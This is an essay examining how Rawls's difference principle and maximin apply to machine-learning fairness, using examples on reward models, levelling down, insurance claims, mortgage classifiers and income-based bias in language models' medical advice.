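With language models, there is often no right answer from which to calculate a loss, so developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers. They train a "reward model" to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people disagree, a single reward model mostly reflects the majority's preferences.

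A 2024 method called MaxMin-RLHF groups people by their preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest group's score. Among 100 people, for example, 80 might like brief answers and 20 might like long explanations. If brief answers score 9 with the majority and 3 with the minority, their average is 7.8. If medium-length answers score 7 and 6, their average is 6.8. Ordinary training would favour brief answers because their average is higher, while MaxMin-RLHF would favour medium ones because their lowest score is 6 rather than 3.

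When researchers use reward models to find the worst-off group, they pick the people whose preferences the AI model satisfies least. Those people might all be well-paid lawyers who like detailed answers. Rawls used primary goods, such as income and rights, to identify the worst-off because he wanted to avoid comparing people's satisfaction. Comparing groups by reward also assumes that a score of 6 from one reward model means the same as a 6 from another. If the minority are harsher judges, they will look worse off than they are.

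### Is accuracy the right thing to share out?

Apart from the work on preferences, these methods treat performance as the good to be distributed justly. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) doubted this approach because he thought it unclear whether people can possess or use accuracy as they can money. His main objection was that, even if they can, accuracy is at best a means to something else, and the same amount of it can do very different things for different people.

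Lundgard was extending the economist Amartya Sen's argument against primary goods. A train ticket is of little use to a wheelchair user if the station has no ramp. Sen proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what people are really able to do and be, and Lundgard wanted AI researchers to do the same.

One of Lundgard's examples is an experiment in which Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on software that suggests the next word in a text message. Such software tends to work worse for African-American English than for Standard American English, and the method raised accuracy for the dialect. Lundgard pointed out that some speakers might welcome this, while others might find it stereotyping to have a phone imitate the way they talk. The researchers had anonymous online workers judge the software, but told them to respond as if they spoke one variety or the other, so the results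 could not show what speakers of the dialect wanted.

The best reply is that a group's score describes its members' chances, even though no individual has a score of this kind. If a group's sensitivity is 0.55, an ill patient in our hospital about whom we know only the group has a 55 per cent chance of being found, and with it a chance of a place in the care programme. Rawls also compared groups by the prospects of their typical members. He preferred to measure the means people have because anyone can check them. Lundgard agreed that a measure of justice must be open to public checking. He proposed that the people affected choose the capabilities that matter and that developers improve the system until everyone reaches a threshold, but he accepted that the people affected might never agree on a list.

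This reply holds when a correct prediction reliably leads to a benefit, as in cancer screening where treatment is available. It is much weaker for word suggestions. It fails for police face recognition, where better accuracy for a minority may only make its members easier to watch. Even in a hospital, a model might identify every ill villager without helping them if the programme is a day's journey away. Developers should probably have to show that the score they maximise leads to something the worst-served group values, using evidence other than the score itself.

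### Levelling down

Many fairness methods try to make groups' scores equal, which is a different goal from maximin. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this often leads to levelling down. They imagined a screening program that misses more future lung cancers among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can find more of the Black patients' cancers by lowering the threshold for classifying them as high risk, until lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and helps no Black patients.

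Developers can make the better-served group worse off without intending to. They usually look for the most accurate model that meets an equality target. Changing decisions in borderline cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have borderline cases. The most accurate way to reach equality is therefore to move some people up in the worse-served group and some down in the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this by running the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on a standard set of census records. They let the model be slightly more complex than in the example and tried three fairness measures. Each time, the worse-performing group improved and the better-performing group got worse. They found the same pattern with a method from IBM's toolkit. Developers often miss this pattern because they report only the gap between groups. If two groups score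 0.80 and 0.60, either raising the lower score to 0.75 or cutting the higher one to 0.65 reduces the gap to 0.05.

These tests alone do not prove levelling down, because the losses might have been necessary for the gains. So Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced the equality target with a floor, a minimum rate that every group must reach. Women's rate of favourable decisions then rose to match men's, which did not fall. Overall accuracy was lower than under the equality target. They tested this on the same records they had used to tune the model, so the results show that levelling up is possible but not how well it works on new cases. Levelling up also needs resources. A clinic can offer more scans if it has the staff, but a hospital with a fixed number of places cannot select more patients from one group without selecting fewer from another.

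Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found a more extreme result on the celebrity photographs. Compared with ordinary training, a range of published fairness methods narrowed the gaps but reduced accuracy for both the best and the worst group. Large networks had again fitted the training data almost perfectly, so balancing errors on those data achieved nothing. The gaps shrank because the models had become worse in general.

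Zietlow and colleagues recommended judging models by the error rate of the worst group and collecting more data on that group. Instead of collecting new data, they generated artificial photographs of whichever group the model did worst on in images held back from training. With four groups, the worst group's accuracy rose from 61.74 to 68.06 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37 to 85.77. With only two groups and a smaller training set, both figures rose slightly.

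Maximin avoids much of this. If some model gives every group an error rate of 0.25, the highest group error rate under the minimax model cannot be above 0.25, because minimax picks the model whose highest group error rate is lowest. As Diana and colleagues pointed out, no group therefore does worse under minimax than under equal error rates.

Maximin allows levelling down. If one model has error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 for two groups and another has 0.20 for both, maximin ranks them equally, even though the second is worse for one group and better for neither. Developers therefore need a rule for breaking ties. Leximin would choose the first model. So would a rule from Martinez and colleagues, which selects the most accurate model overall from those with the best result for the worst group. The fairness toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) can apply this rule.

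### The gap or the floor

Maximin allows a gap of any size between groups, provided that the worst-served group could not do better. Suppose a company builds speech recognition from recordings of city-dwellers in their twenties, who are easy to recruit and quick to give feedback. The company can defend the choice in Rawlsian terms by saying that fast progress now will help older and rural speakers later. Often it won't, because a system built around young voices does not transfer easily to others, and the company may never do the work of adapting it. This is a reason to doubt maximin as a standard and to require roughly equal performance for every group from the start.

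One argument for equality is that people stop using software that serves them badly. If older speakers give up on speech software, the company collects fewer recordings of them, and the next version serves them even worse. But Shah and colleagues report that Hashimoto and colleagues studied this kind of feedback and found that maximin keeps the gap from growing over time, whereas insisting on near-equality may not. The risk that people will leave is therefore a reason to help the worst-served group quickly, but it doesn't clearly favour equality.

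A large gap can also be a sign that the model relies on cues that hold for only one group. If young reviewers use "slow" as a complaint and older ones use it as praise, a model trained on young people's reviews will misread older people's. Closing the gap would push the model towards cues that work for everyone. Improving results for the worst-off group can have the same effect, as group DRO broke a misleading link between hair colour and sex without an equality target.

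The case for equality is strongest when people compare themselves or compete. Early users set everyone's expectations, so people for whom a celebrated product fails may be more disappointed than if it had been mediocre for everyone. Inequality can do more concrete harm when people compete. Suppose two people earn their living by transcribing interviews, and the software is 95 per cent accurate for the younger and 80 per cent for the older. An update raises these figures to 99 and 82. The software now works better for both, but the younger worker is so much faster that clients leave the older one. Maximin applied to accuracy misses this loss, which Rawls's own principle would count because it applies to income.

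Even levelling down can be defensible as a temporary tactic. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Developers could similarly limit a model's accuracy for its best-served customers, to give a company a commercial reason to make it work for the rest. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such cases are rare in AI, and that the tactic is unsuitable for cancer screening, where delay could lead to deaths. In other cases, a developer who wants a smaller gap can require that no group's score falls, so that the gap can only close if the worse-served groups improve.

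## Is the group a system serves worst the worst-off group in society?

The group a system serves worst is often not the worst-off group in society. In the invented hospital, the subgroup that the current model serves worst is neither the poorest nor the sickest. A manager who picks Model 3 to help that subgroup lowers sensitivity for both the poorest and the sickest groups.

That manager is using the subgroup framing, which identifies the worst-off by how one system treats or performs for each group. In the societal framing, the worst-off are the people with the lowest overall position in society, however well the system serves them. Training methods that give more weight to the worst-scoring group use the subgroup framing. Rawls used the societal framing, and Westerstrand kept it when applying Rawls's theory to AI's effects on democracy and government.

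*MinMax fairness*, a 2022 paper, defends the subgroup framing as Rawlsian, arguing that Rawls's veil of ignorance and priority for the worst-off lead to choosing the algorithm whose highest group error is lowest. People who are about to face a lending algorithm, and do not know which group they belong to, might well want the group it serves worst to do as well as possible. But in that story they know nothing about their lives except that an algorithm will judge them. If they also wondered whether they would be rich or poor, they might accept a few more mistakes about rich applicants in return for fewer about poor ones, since a refused loan usually hurts a poor family more.

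*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* uses "difference principle" only for Rawls's own rule, which is maximin applied in one context under specific conditions, and calls other uses of the rule "maximin". This seems a good habit, because developers who follow it can't rely on Rawls's name and have to explain why the lowest score deserves priority in their own case.

Developers have some reasons to focus on the group their system serves worst. They can measure the system's errors but usually know little about how its users' lives are going. They are also responsible for those errors in a way that they are not responsible for poverty. But people live with the combined effect of everything that happens to them, and someone whom one program serves badly may have plenty of other ways to get what they need.

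### An insurance company and the claims it refuses

The subgroup framing can go badly wrong when the group consists of the people a system makes mistakes about. Suppose 1,000 people jointly own the mutual company that insures them. Each has a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000 this year, so about 50 will suffer a loss. A model decides which claims are valid. It approves 45 of the 50 valid claims, refuses the other 5, and approves 5 claims from people who lost nothing. The company pays out 500,000, so it charges everyone a premium of 500.

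| What happens | Members | Result with insurance | Result without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payment | 945 | −500 | 0 |
| Loss, claim paid | 45 | −500 | −10,000 |
| Loss, valid claim refused | 5 | −10,500 | −10,000 |
| No loss, invalid claim paid | 5 | +9,500 | 0 |

If the worst-off are the five people whose valid claims the model refuses, then under maximin it is better to have no insurance at all, because these people lose the premium as well as the 10,000. Better software would not change this, since any insurer that charges a premium and wrongly refuses even one full claim leaves that person worse off than no insurer would. A better model can even rank lower under maximin. If the company refused one valid claim instead of five, it would pay out 40,000 more, the premium would rise to 540, and the lowest result would fall to −10,540.

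Leaving the wrongly refused out of the comparison would avoid this problem, but it seems perverse to judge a claims model while ignoring the people it wrongs. Rawls did limit the least advantaged to people "within the normal range", partly because he thought that pity for extreme cases could distort our moral judgement. Almost everyone who remains ends up 500 worse off, and presumably prefers that to a 5 per cent chance of losing 10,000, since they bought the policy.

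It makes more sense to compare people's prospects when they sign up, before anyone can know whether they will be in the group whose valid claims the company refuses. Insurance cuts each member's chance of a heavy loss from 5 per cent to half a per cent, at the same average cost, so it easily passes the test. This comparison is also closer to Rawls's method, because he compared social positions by the prospects of the people who start out in them.

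That calculation assumes the model's mistakes could affect any member. Suppose instead that 100 of the members write their claims in a second language, and the model often misreads these claims. It refuses four of their five valid claims, and none of the mistaken payments go to them. Together they pay 50,000 in premiums and get 10,000 back. Counting the losses the company doesn't cover, the policy costs each of them 900 on average, compared with 500 if they had no insurance.

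Here the subgroup framing reveals a real wrong that the overall figures hide. But these 100 people may not be the worst-off in society. They could be surgeons whom local hospitals recruited from abroad. They would still have a good complaint, because the company takes their money and does not deliver what it sold them. Their complaint is about unequal treatment, and it would be just as good if they were the richest people in town.

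### Who belongs to the population?

The insurance example counts only the company's members. Rawls was choosing principles for a whole society, so everyone in it counted, but it is not obvious whom to count when judging a single system.

Courts in the United States use programs that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Researchers who study the fairness of these programs usually sort defendants into four groups, by whether the program rated them high-risk and whether they reoffended. These groups include everyone the program classifies, but leave out the people a released defendant might attack, the taxpayers who pay for needless detention, and the children of people in jail.

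The choice of population matters a great deal under maximin, which gives the worst-off absolute priority. If only defendants count, the worst-off are probably those whom the program wrongly labels dangerous, and maximin favours releasing nearly everyone. If possible victims also count, the worst-off may be the people whom released defendants injure or kill, and maximin favours detaining nearly everyone. The difference principle cannot settle which population is right, because applying it requires having already chosen one.

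Most systems affect people they never classify. A recruitment program affects the future colleagues of whoever gets the job, and a book recommender affects the authors it never recommends. In our hospital, relatives may end up nursing the patients the model misses. Some design teams use prompt cards to help think of such people. The cards are useful, but a longer list of affected people does not determine whose position should count, or how much.

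People who could use a system but don't are even easier to overlook. Companies often test software on a random sample of current users, which represents their customers but leaves out people who gave up on the product or never tried it. Suppose that people over 70 make up 15 per cent of a country's adults but only 1 per cent of a dictation app's users, because early versions worked badly for them. A random sample of 1,000 users will include about ten people over 70, which is too few to reveal much.

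The score of a badly served group can rise because its members leave. Say the app has 1,000 rural users who all dictate equally often. It gets 60 per cent of words right for the 600 who speak a strong dialect and 90 per cent for the other 400, an average of 72 per cent. If 500 of the dialect speakers give up, the average rises to 84 per cent although the software has not changed, and a company that tracked only this figure would think the app had improved.

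Testing on people from the whole population, whether or not they use the product, would solve much of this problem. It costs more, though, and the company still has to decide which population to draw from. The societal framing also depends on that choice. Rawls applied the difference principle within a single country, and in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he declined to extend it to the whole world. A dictation app may have users in fifty countries, and the poorest people in the richest country may have more than the average person in the poorest country. A company that tried to help the worst-off in each country would probably work on different languages from one that tried to help the worst-off across all fifty.

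### Maximin in every system

Franke (2024) argued in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that even if developers solved these problems and every system in a country did as much as it could for its own worst-off, the worst-off overall might not get the best possible result. The difference principle lacks the aggregation property, meaning that following it in every part does not ensure that the whole follows it. Strict equality has this property, since two people who get equal amounts from every system also have equal totals.

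In an invented case, two systems distribute benefits to Dana and Eli. The first can either give each of them 3, or give Dana 2 and Eli 9. The second can either give each of them 3, or give Dana 9 and Eli 2.

| First system (Dana, Eli) | Second system (Dana, Eli) | Dana's total | Eli's total | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3, 3 | 9, 2 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, 9 | 3, 3 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
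| 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Maximin within each system gives Dana and Eli 3 each, because the lowest share is then 3 instead of 2. Across both systems they end up with 6 each, although both could have had 11. Under the unequal splits, the person who did badly in one system would have done well in the other, but neither developer can see that by looking at one system alone.

A different problem can arise with just one system when people start out unequal. Suppose Dana already has 1 and Eli has 20. The system can give Dana 3 and Eli 2, or it can give Dana 5 and Eli 1. Maximin applied only to what the system gives out picks the first option, because the smaller gain is 2 instead of 1. Dana then has 4 in total and Eli has 22. Under the second option they would have 6 and 21, so maximin applied to total holdings picks the second. Counting only the system's benefits therefore protects Eli,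 though he has more than three times as much as Dana under either option.

The same arithmetic shows that maximin within each system is harmless when the same people come last everywhere. If Dana starts with less than Eli and gets less than he does under every option in every system, her total is always the lowest. Giving her as much as possible in each system then gives her as much as possible overall, so the subgroup and societal framings agree.

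It matters a lot whether the same people come last in every system. Suppose ten systems each offer Dana and Eli a choice between 3 each and a coin toss that gives one of them 9 and the other 2. Applying maximin in every system gives them 30 each in total. If all ten systems use the coin toss instead, and the tosses are independent, both finish with more than 30 unless one of them wins at most one toss, which has about a 2 per cent chance of happening. But if whoever loses the first toss also loses the other nine, that person finishes with 20.

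There is reason to think real disadvantages pile up in this way. Gabriel cites the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who pointed out that a lender who labels someone a risk and charges more for the loan makes that person more likely to default. The default then counts against the borrower the next time. Gabriel also cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who described a similar loop in public services, where people on benefits have to hand over more data, which officials then use to single them out for more scrutiny. Priority in each system would help people caught in such loops, but someone has to look at more than one system to find out who they are.

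*If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, agreed that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. It suggested that taxing billionaires or giving everyone a basic income might do more to reduce inequality, and stressed the need for collective action.

The second Dana and Eli case supports this. Changing the system's choice would give Dana 2 more, while a tax could move 5 from Eli to her. A basic income also reaches people whom no software has classified, including everyone who gave up on the dictation app. If developers could rely on the government to redistribute, they might reasonably aim for the largest total benefit instead of trying to help the worst-off themselves.

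Relying on such taxes has two problems. Governments may never pass them, and a developer who counts on them makes the worst-off wait in the meantime. Money also does not make up for every harm. A basic income cannot give back the months a patient lost because the model missed her cancer. Gabriel makes a related point about self-respect. Someone whom every hiring program rejects might live decently on transfers and still conclude that society has no use for her. Gabriel also thinks people designing a system have chances to prevent inequality that they no longer have once it is running.

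### Are AI systems part of the basic structure?

Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, so the dispute depends partly on whether software belongs to that structure. Gabriel argues that some software does. He sees institutions such as courts and welfare offices as mixtures of people and technology, so a program that helps run one becomes part of how it works.

He gives two reasons, both from Rawls. The first is that the principles apply to whatever a society needs to maintain "background justice", the conditions that keep people's dealings with one another fair over time. A long series of voluntary bargains can leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Taxes and public services are supposed to prevent this, and systems that decide on credit, insurance and welfare are now part of how a society does so, because they determine what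 opportunities follow from a person's past choices. The second is that the principles apply to practices with a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Losing food aid or housing because of a program's decision clearly has such an effect.

Gabriel's standard requires such a system to do as much for the most disadvantaged people as any alternative design could. A system that improves their position can still fall short, and one that leaves them worse off in absolute terms fails, however efficient it is.

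The opposing case can draw on Rawls himself, who in 1974 called maximin "a macro, not a micro principle" and gave a doctor's treatment of patients as an example of a small-scale matter that calls for other principles. This makes it awkward to cite him in support of a rule for hospital software.

Rawls's argument from caution also fits most software poorly, since developers can usually reverse their choices and people behind the veil of ignorance cannot. A program that picked horses by maximin would always advise against betting, since any bet can lose. A guide that recommended only museums a visitor was sure to like would be less useful than one that took a few chances. Laws and treaties about AI are closer to the choice Rawls describes, because they cover almost everyone and are hard to undo. On this view, the difference principle belongs in the tax code and the rules that govern AI systems,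 but only rarely in the systems themselves.

The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, raised a different Rawlsian doubt, that a system which decides by prediction may be unfair even if its data and outcomes are good. Rawls described free citizens as "self-authenticating sources of claims", meaning they are entitled to make demands on institutions in their own name, and such a system does not have to answer those demands. The objection seems strongest where an office refuses people something they have a right to, such as bail or benefits, on the grounds that people like them tend to cause trouble. It seems weaker where a hospital uses predictions to offer extra care, provided that patients the model passes over can ask for a place and are told why if they are refused.

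*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) takes a position in between. It argues that Rawls intended to describe how a just society would function, not to govern every algorithmic decision, but that his principles should also apply on a smaller scale because companies are part of society and help shape it.

"On a smaller scale" could mean that a company, as well as a government, should care about society's worst-off, or that a company should treat its own worst-served customers as if they were society's worst-off. Companies' influence on society is a good reason for the first but no reason for the second. Gabriel's wording also leaves this open. He asks whether a system does the most it can for "the least advantaged member of that system", and soon afterwards writes about the most disadvantaged member of society. If the first phrase means the person who gets least from the system,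 the two standards conflict whenever that person is someone like Eli.

A system can also belong to the basic structure without having to satisfy the difference principle on its own. In the passage Gabriel quotes, Rawls defined the basic structure by how the major institutions "fit together into one system". A sales tax takes a larger share of income from the poor, but it can still be part of the best arrangement for them if it pays for schools and clinics worth more to them than the tax. The same could be true of a program that checks tax returns or sets insurance prices. It would be a mistake to reject such a program for its effect on the poorest without looking at what the rest of the arrangement does for them.

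The distinction between one system and society as a whole would matter less if a single model controlled most of what makes people better or worse off. If a government used one model to set every household's taxes, benefits and health insurance premiums, maximin within that model would come close to maximin for society, although the model still wouldn't control wages and rents. Hospital software controls far less than this.

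It is harder to say whether most systems belong to the basic structure. Gabriel thinks that search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound effects, since they influence what people believe and want, but he is less sure that background justice depends on them. He adds that justice still applies to systems outside the basic structure. Rawls did not count the press as part of the basic structure, yet he held that a just society must organise it so that citizens' political liberties keep their fair value. Gabriel suggests that people who build new technologies have a similar duty to support just institutions and not to undermine them. This duty is weaker than the difference principle. It would forbid the hospital from selling its patients' records to a lender that used them to turn down sick people, but it would not settle which of three models the hospital should buy.

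### The developer's reply

Developers who use the subgroup framing can reply that they control one system and cannot set taxes or redesign the economy, so the best they can do for the worst-off is to help the people their system serves worst.

The premise is often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. In the second Dana and Eli case, the developer controls only one system and can still choose the option that gives Dana 5. A food bank controls only food, but it can still ask who is poor. Limited control restricts what developers can offer, but they can still judge each option by people's overall position.

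A company that makes a dictation app doesn't know what its users earn, and asking would be intrusive. If it knows nothing else about their lives, its own error rates may be its best guide to who is worst off. But developers could often learn more easily. Public statistics describe income and health by neighbourhood, and a hospital already holds its patients' medical histories. Ignorance is a weaker reason to rely on error rates when this information is easier to obtain.

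It has more force in the first Dana and Eli case, where the good outcome requires two developers to act together. If the first developer chooses 3 each, the lowest total will be 6 or 5, depending on what the second does. If the first developer chooses 2 for Dana and 9 for Eli, the lowest total will be 5 or 11. The equal option is no safer, since either choice could leave someone with 5. With these figures, the unequal option gives a higher expected lowest total whenever there is more than a one in seven chance that the second developer will also choose the unequal option. But developers can work this out only if they know what the other system offers, and if the second system also favoured Eli, the unequal option would be a mistake.

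The claim to control only one system is false for some organisations. A city government may run software for both housing and benefits, and a hospital may buy one program to send appointment reminders and another to fill its care programme. These organisations can compare their systems themselves. Where different organisations run the systems, a regulator would have to make the comparison, and regulators usually look at one product at a time.

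The reply also holds only if a developer's scores describe what happens to people. Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people in practice, and that we have to examine a system within the organisation that uses it.

Suppose 100 members of the hospital's small subgroup need the care programme, and nurses telephone to offer places only during working hours, when one in five of these patients picks up. The current model finds 55 of them, so 11 get a place. Model 3 finds 70, so 14 get one. If the hospital kept its current model but called in the evening, and two in five picked up, 22 would get a place. A manager who thought only about the model would overlook evening calls, which would take staff time but help the subgroup far more than Model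 3 would, without lowering sensitivity for the poorest and the sickest.

The reply is partly right, because the people who run a system owe something to everyone it serves. If a model misses a rich woman's tumour because it was trained mostly on men's scans, she has a legitimate complaint against the hospital, which owes her competent care whatever her place in society. Comparing scores across groups is a good way to find such failures. But the duty to provide competent care does not come from the difference principle, and the hospital has met it once it serves every group adequately. If sensitivity were 0.84 for the small subgroup and 0.86 for the low-income patients, a manager with money for one improvement could reasonably spend it on the low-income patients.

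## Are the worst-off the socio-economically disadvantaged?

A manager who spends that money on low-income patients is close to Rawls, who ranked people mainly by income and wealth. In the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described "relevant social positions", the viewpoints from which to judge a whole society, and supposed that most people hold two. One is equal citizenship, which everyone shares if the society is just, and the other is a place in the distribution of income and wealth.

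Rawls picked these positions because they are starting places, which people mostly do not choose. People get no separate claim from positions they enter voluntarily, such as a job. Workers in an industry that needs tariffs may lose when their country adopts free trade, but Rawls held that free trade can still be just if it is best from the viewpoint of equal citizens or the least advantaged. By the same reasoning, the people a dictation app serves worst would not be the worst-off merely because it serves them worst.

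Money also affects how much harm a mistake does. If the hospital's model misses a rich patient, she can pay for a private scan, while a poor patient may have to wait until he is ill enough for the emergency room. A low income makes it harder to hire a lawyer, move away from a polluted street or stay in education, so people who are short of money are usually short of other things too. Governments can also measure and transfer income, which they can't do with talent.

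Medicine may be a partial exception. Rawls thought we could judge reasonable public health measures from the viewpoint of equal citizenship and set aside their unequal effects on rich and poor, because the measures serve interests that everyone shares. But he added the condition that the society's inequalities are already just, and few hospitals could claim to work in such a society.

### Race and sex in ideal theory

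Sex or race also becomes a relevant position where a society bases unequal basic rights on it, because people cannot change it. Rawls later said the same of unequal opportunities based on sex or race.

Rawls didn't expect a just society to need these extra positions, and he set out to describe a just society, an approach philosophers call ideal theory. In such a society, the least advantaged have the same basic liberties and fair opportunities as everyone else, but the least money. Rawls conceded that his book left out the problems of existing discrimination. He called this an omission, which would be a fault only if his principles could not justify the laws needed to secure equality for women and minorities.

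The philosopher Charles Mills criticized Rawls for leaving race out of the ranking of who is worst off. In a passage from *The Racial Contract* (1997), quoted in *Racial assumptions in western political philosophy* (2025), he complained that Rawls had written a celebrated book on justice without once mentioning American slavery or its legacy. Mills also objected to the method. Nobody in a perfectly just society would be worse off because of race, so a philosopher who starts by describing that society has no reason to include race in the ranking. If people then use the ranking in the United States, a Black family and a white family with the same income and savings count as equally well off, even if lenders turn down only the Black family and the police stop only its sons.

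In *Black Rights/White Wrongs* (2017), Mills tried to rebuild liberalism rather than abandon it. He proposed that people behind the veil of ignorance should know that their society has a history of white domination, but not their own race, and should choose principles for repairing the damage. *Theorizing Racial Justice* (2026), published five years after his death, continues his criticism of liberal philosophers.

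The political theorist Susan Moller Okin had made a parallel point about women in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). She objected that Rawls counted the family as part of the basic structure but assumed that families were just, without applying his principles to them. A ranking of households by income also misses injustice within the family. Suppose a husband earns 80,000 and his wife, who gave up work to raise their children, earns nothing. The household is comfortable, so neither appears among the worst-off. But he may control the money, and a divorce could leave her near the bottom. Okin thought the veil of ignorance could be a powerful tool for criticising such arrangements, provided that the people behind it don't know their own sex.

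Tommie Shelby, a philosopher at Harvard, answered Mills from within Rawls's theory by appealing to fair equality of opportunity, which ranks above the difference principle. For example, a girl might grow up poor because lenders refused her Black grandparents a mortgage. To give her the same prospects as an equally able child of rich parents, a society would have to undo much of what discrimination did to her family, perhaps through better schools and taxes on inheritance.

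Mills replied that Shelby had turned a principle for distributing advantages into one for correcting past wrongs, and had confused racial injustice with economic injustice. A Black family that grew rich despite discrimination would gain little from Shelby's remedy, although it had been wronged too. Shelby denied both charges. He claimed only that fair opportunity can repair the economic damage racism leaves behind, not that it is a complete answer to racism.

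Shelby's reply seems good enough to keep income and wealth as the measure for the difference principle, because Rawls never relied on that principle alone to deal with discrimination. But it does not help developers who borrow only the difference principle. Where people lack equal liberties or fair opportunities, these developers need a separate check for race and sex, because looking only at income will miss some of the people Rawls's higher-ranked principles protect.

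### How to find the poor in a dataset

Income is the obvious measure of class, but a single year's income can mislead. A medical student on 5,000 a year will probably earn well later, and a pensioner on 15,000 may own a valuable house. Rawls cared about people's prospects over a whole life, and wealth or education can be a better guide to those. Education can mislead too, since a graduate can go bankrupt.

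Researchers often use several measures side by side. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of Chinese language models, varied patients' income, schooling and health insurance separately. Other researchers use area deprivation indices, which rank neighbourhoods by census figures such as income, education, employment and housing. A developer needs only a person's address to use such an index, but the index describes the neighbourhood rather than the person.

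Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, and 20,000 of them live in areas that an index marks as deprived. If 40% of those 20,000 are poor and 10% of the other 80,000 are, each group includes 8,000 poor people. A developer who gives priority to deprived areas will miss half of the city's poor, and 12,000 of the 20,000 people who get priority will not be poor.

Many fairness datasets have no measure of class that developers can use to define groups. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, traces this to the field's roots in concern about discrimination. Many discrimination laws do not cover class. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics, including age, race, sex and disability, but class is not one of them. American equal credit law protects people who receive public assistance, but not everyone with a low income. The European Union's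 Charter of Fundamental Rights does cover social origin and property.

Lawmakers have some reason to treat class differently, since a lender could hardly judge whether an applicant can afford a loan if the law forbade it to consider income. But a developer can let a model use income and still check how the model's decisions affect people with low incomes. Buijsman recommends that developers do this, and that they treat people of low socio-economic status as a group in their own right.

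Developers who lack data on class may hope to use race as a proxy. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 Black and 800 white, and that 100 of the Black applicants and 160 of the white applicants are poor. Black applicants are much more likely to be poor, but more than six in ten poor applicants are white. If the lender has to approve 40 more Black applicants to close a gap, the cheapest way is to pick those who only just missed the threshold, who will tend to be better off than the other Black applicants it refused. After closing the gap this way, the lender may still refuse exactly the same poor people as before.

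### A fairer mortgage classifier

Leying Zou and Warut Khern-am-nuai (2022) trained a model to approve or reject mortgage applications. It favoured other applicants over Black applicants more strongly than its training data did. They used fairness methods to train a second model, which cut the difference in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.46 percentage points. Buijsman used their results to work out which model the difference principle favours.

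| Black applicants | First classifier | Fairer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan | $258,280 | $163,820 |
| Total lent | $1,220 million | $2,047 million |

Approvals rose by 165 per cent for Black applicants and by 6 per cent for everyone else. Black applicants received about $827 million more in total, and other applicants received $740 million less. (Buijsman gives the first figure as $1,273 million, which doesn't match his own counts and averages.)

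The average loan to a Black applicant fell by 36 per cent, but this could have happened without anyone's loan shrinking. If the 4,722 people whom the first classifier approved kept the same loans, the average fell because the 7,772 new borrowers got smaller ones, of about $106,000 on average. Small loans might even mean that the fairer classifier reached poorer people, who tend to buy cheaper homes.

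Buijsman worried more about false positives, which he took to be people who get loans they cannot afford. The false positive rate across all applicants rose by 362 per cent. He thought it possible that more than half of the approved Black applicants were false positives, though Zou and Khern-am-nuai did not report the number. A family that defaults can lose its home and its good credit. Suppose each default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. Black applicants as a group then gain if fewer than a third of the 7,772 new borrowers (about 2,590 people) default, and lose if half do.

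Public mortgage records in the United States show whether a lender approved an application, not whether the borrower repaid. If the classifiers learned from records like these, a false positive is someone whom the original lender turned down. Some of those refusals may have been the discrimination that the second classifier was meant to correct, in which case the rise in false positives would be weak evidence of more defaults.

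Buijsman concluded that the fairer classifier is the better choice if it leaves Black applicants better off overall in the long run, even if it is less accurate, as long as it does not ruin the bank. He accepted that Black applicants may not be exactly the worst-off, but pointed out that they are worse off than the average other applicant, which is a much weaker claim. People who apply for a mortgage usually have a steady income and some savings, so the poorest people of every race rarely appear in the data. Some of the applicants who shared the $740 million loss may also have been poorer than some of the Black applicants who gained. To choose a classifier by its effect on the poor, a lender would need to know how approvals, loan sizes and defaults changed for low-income applicants of every race.

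Black applicants can have a strong claim even if they are not the poorest. If lenders turned them down because of their race, they did not have a fair opportunity, and Rawls treated race as a relevant position in such cases. A lender could choose the fairer classifier on those grounds, but it would have to justify the choice in terms of fair opportunity, since calling Black applicants "the worst-off" would not explain it.

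### Medical advice for patients labelled as poor

Researchers can test language models without records of anyone's income by changing a patient's class in an invented case and seeing whether the model's advice changes. Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest such test in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a statement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the team worked, they gave each patient in 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different backgrounds while keeping the medical details the same. Nine language models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations.

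The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients labelled as high-income, and were more likely to recommend no further tests for patients labelled as low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as homeless. Changing the instructions reduced the bias in 67 per cent of cases for one model, GPT-4o. Because the patients were invented, these results don't show how much the poorer patients would have lost, and a richer patient would have gained nothing from an unnecessary scan.

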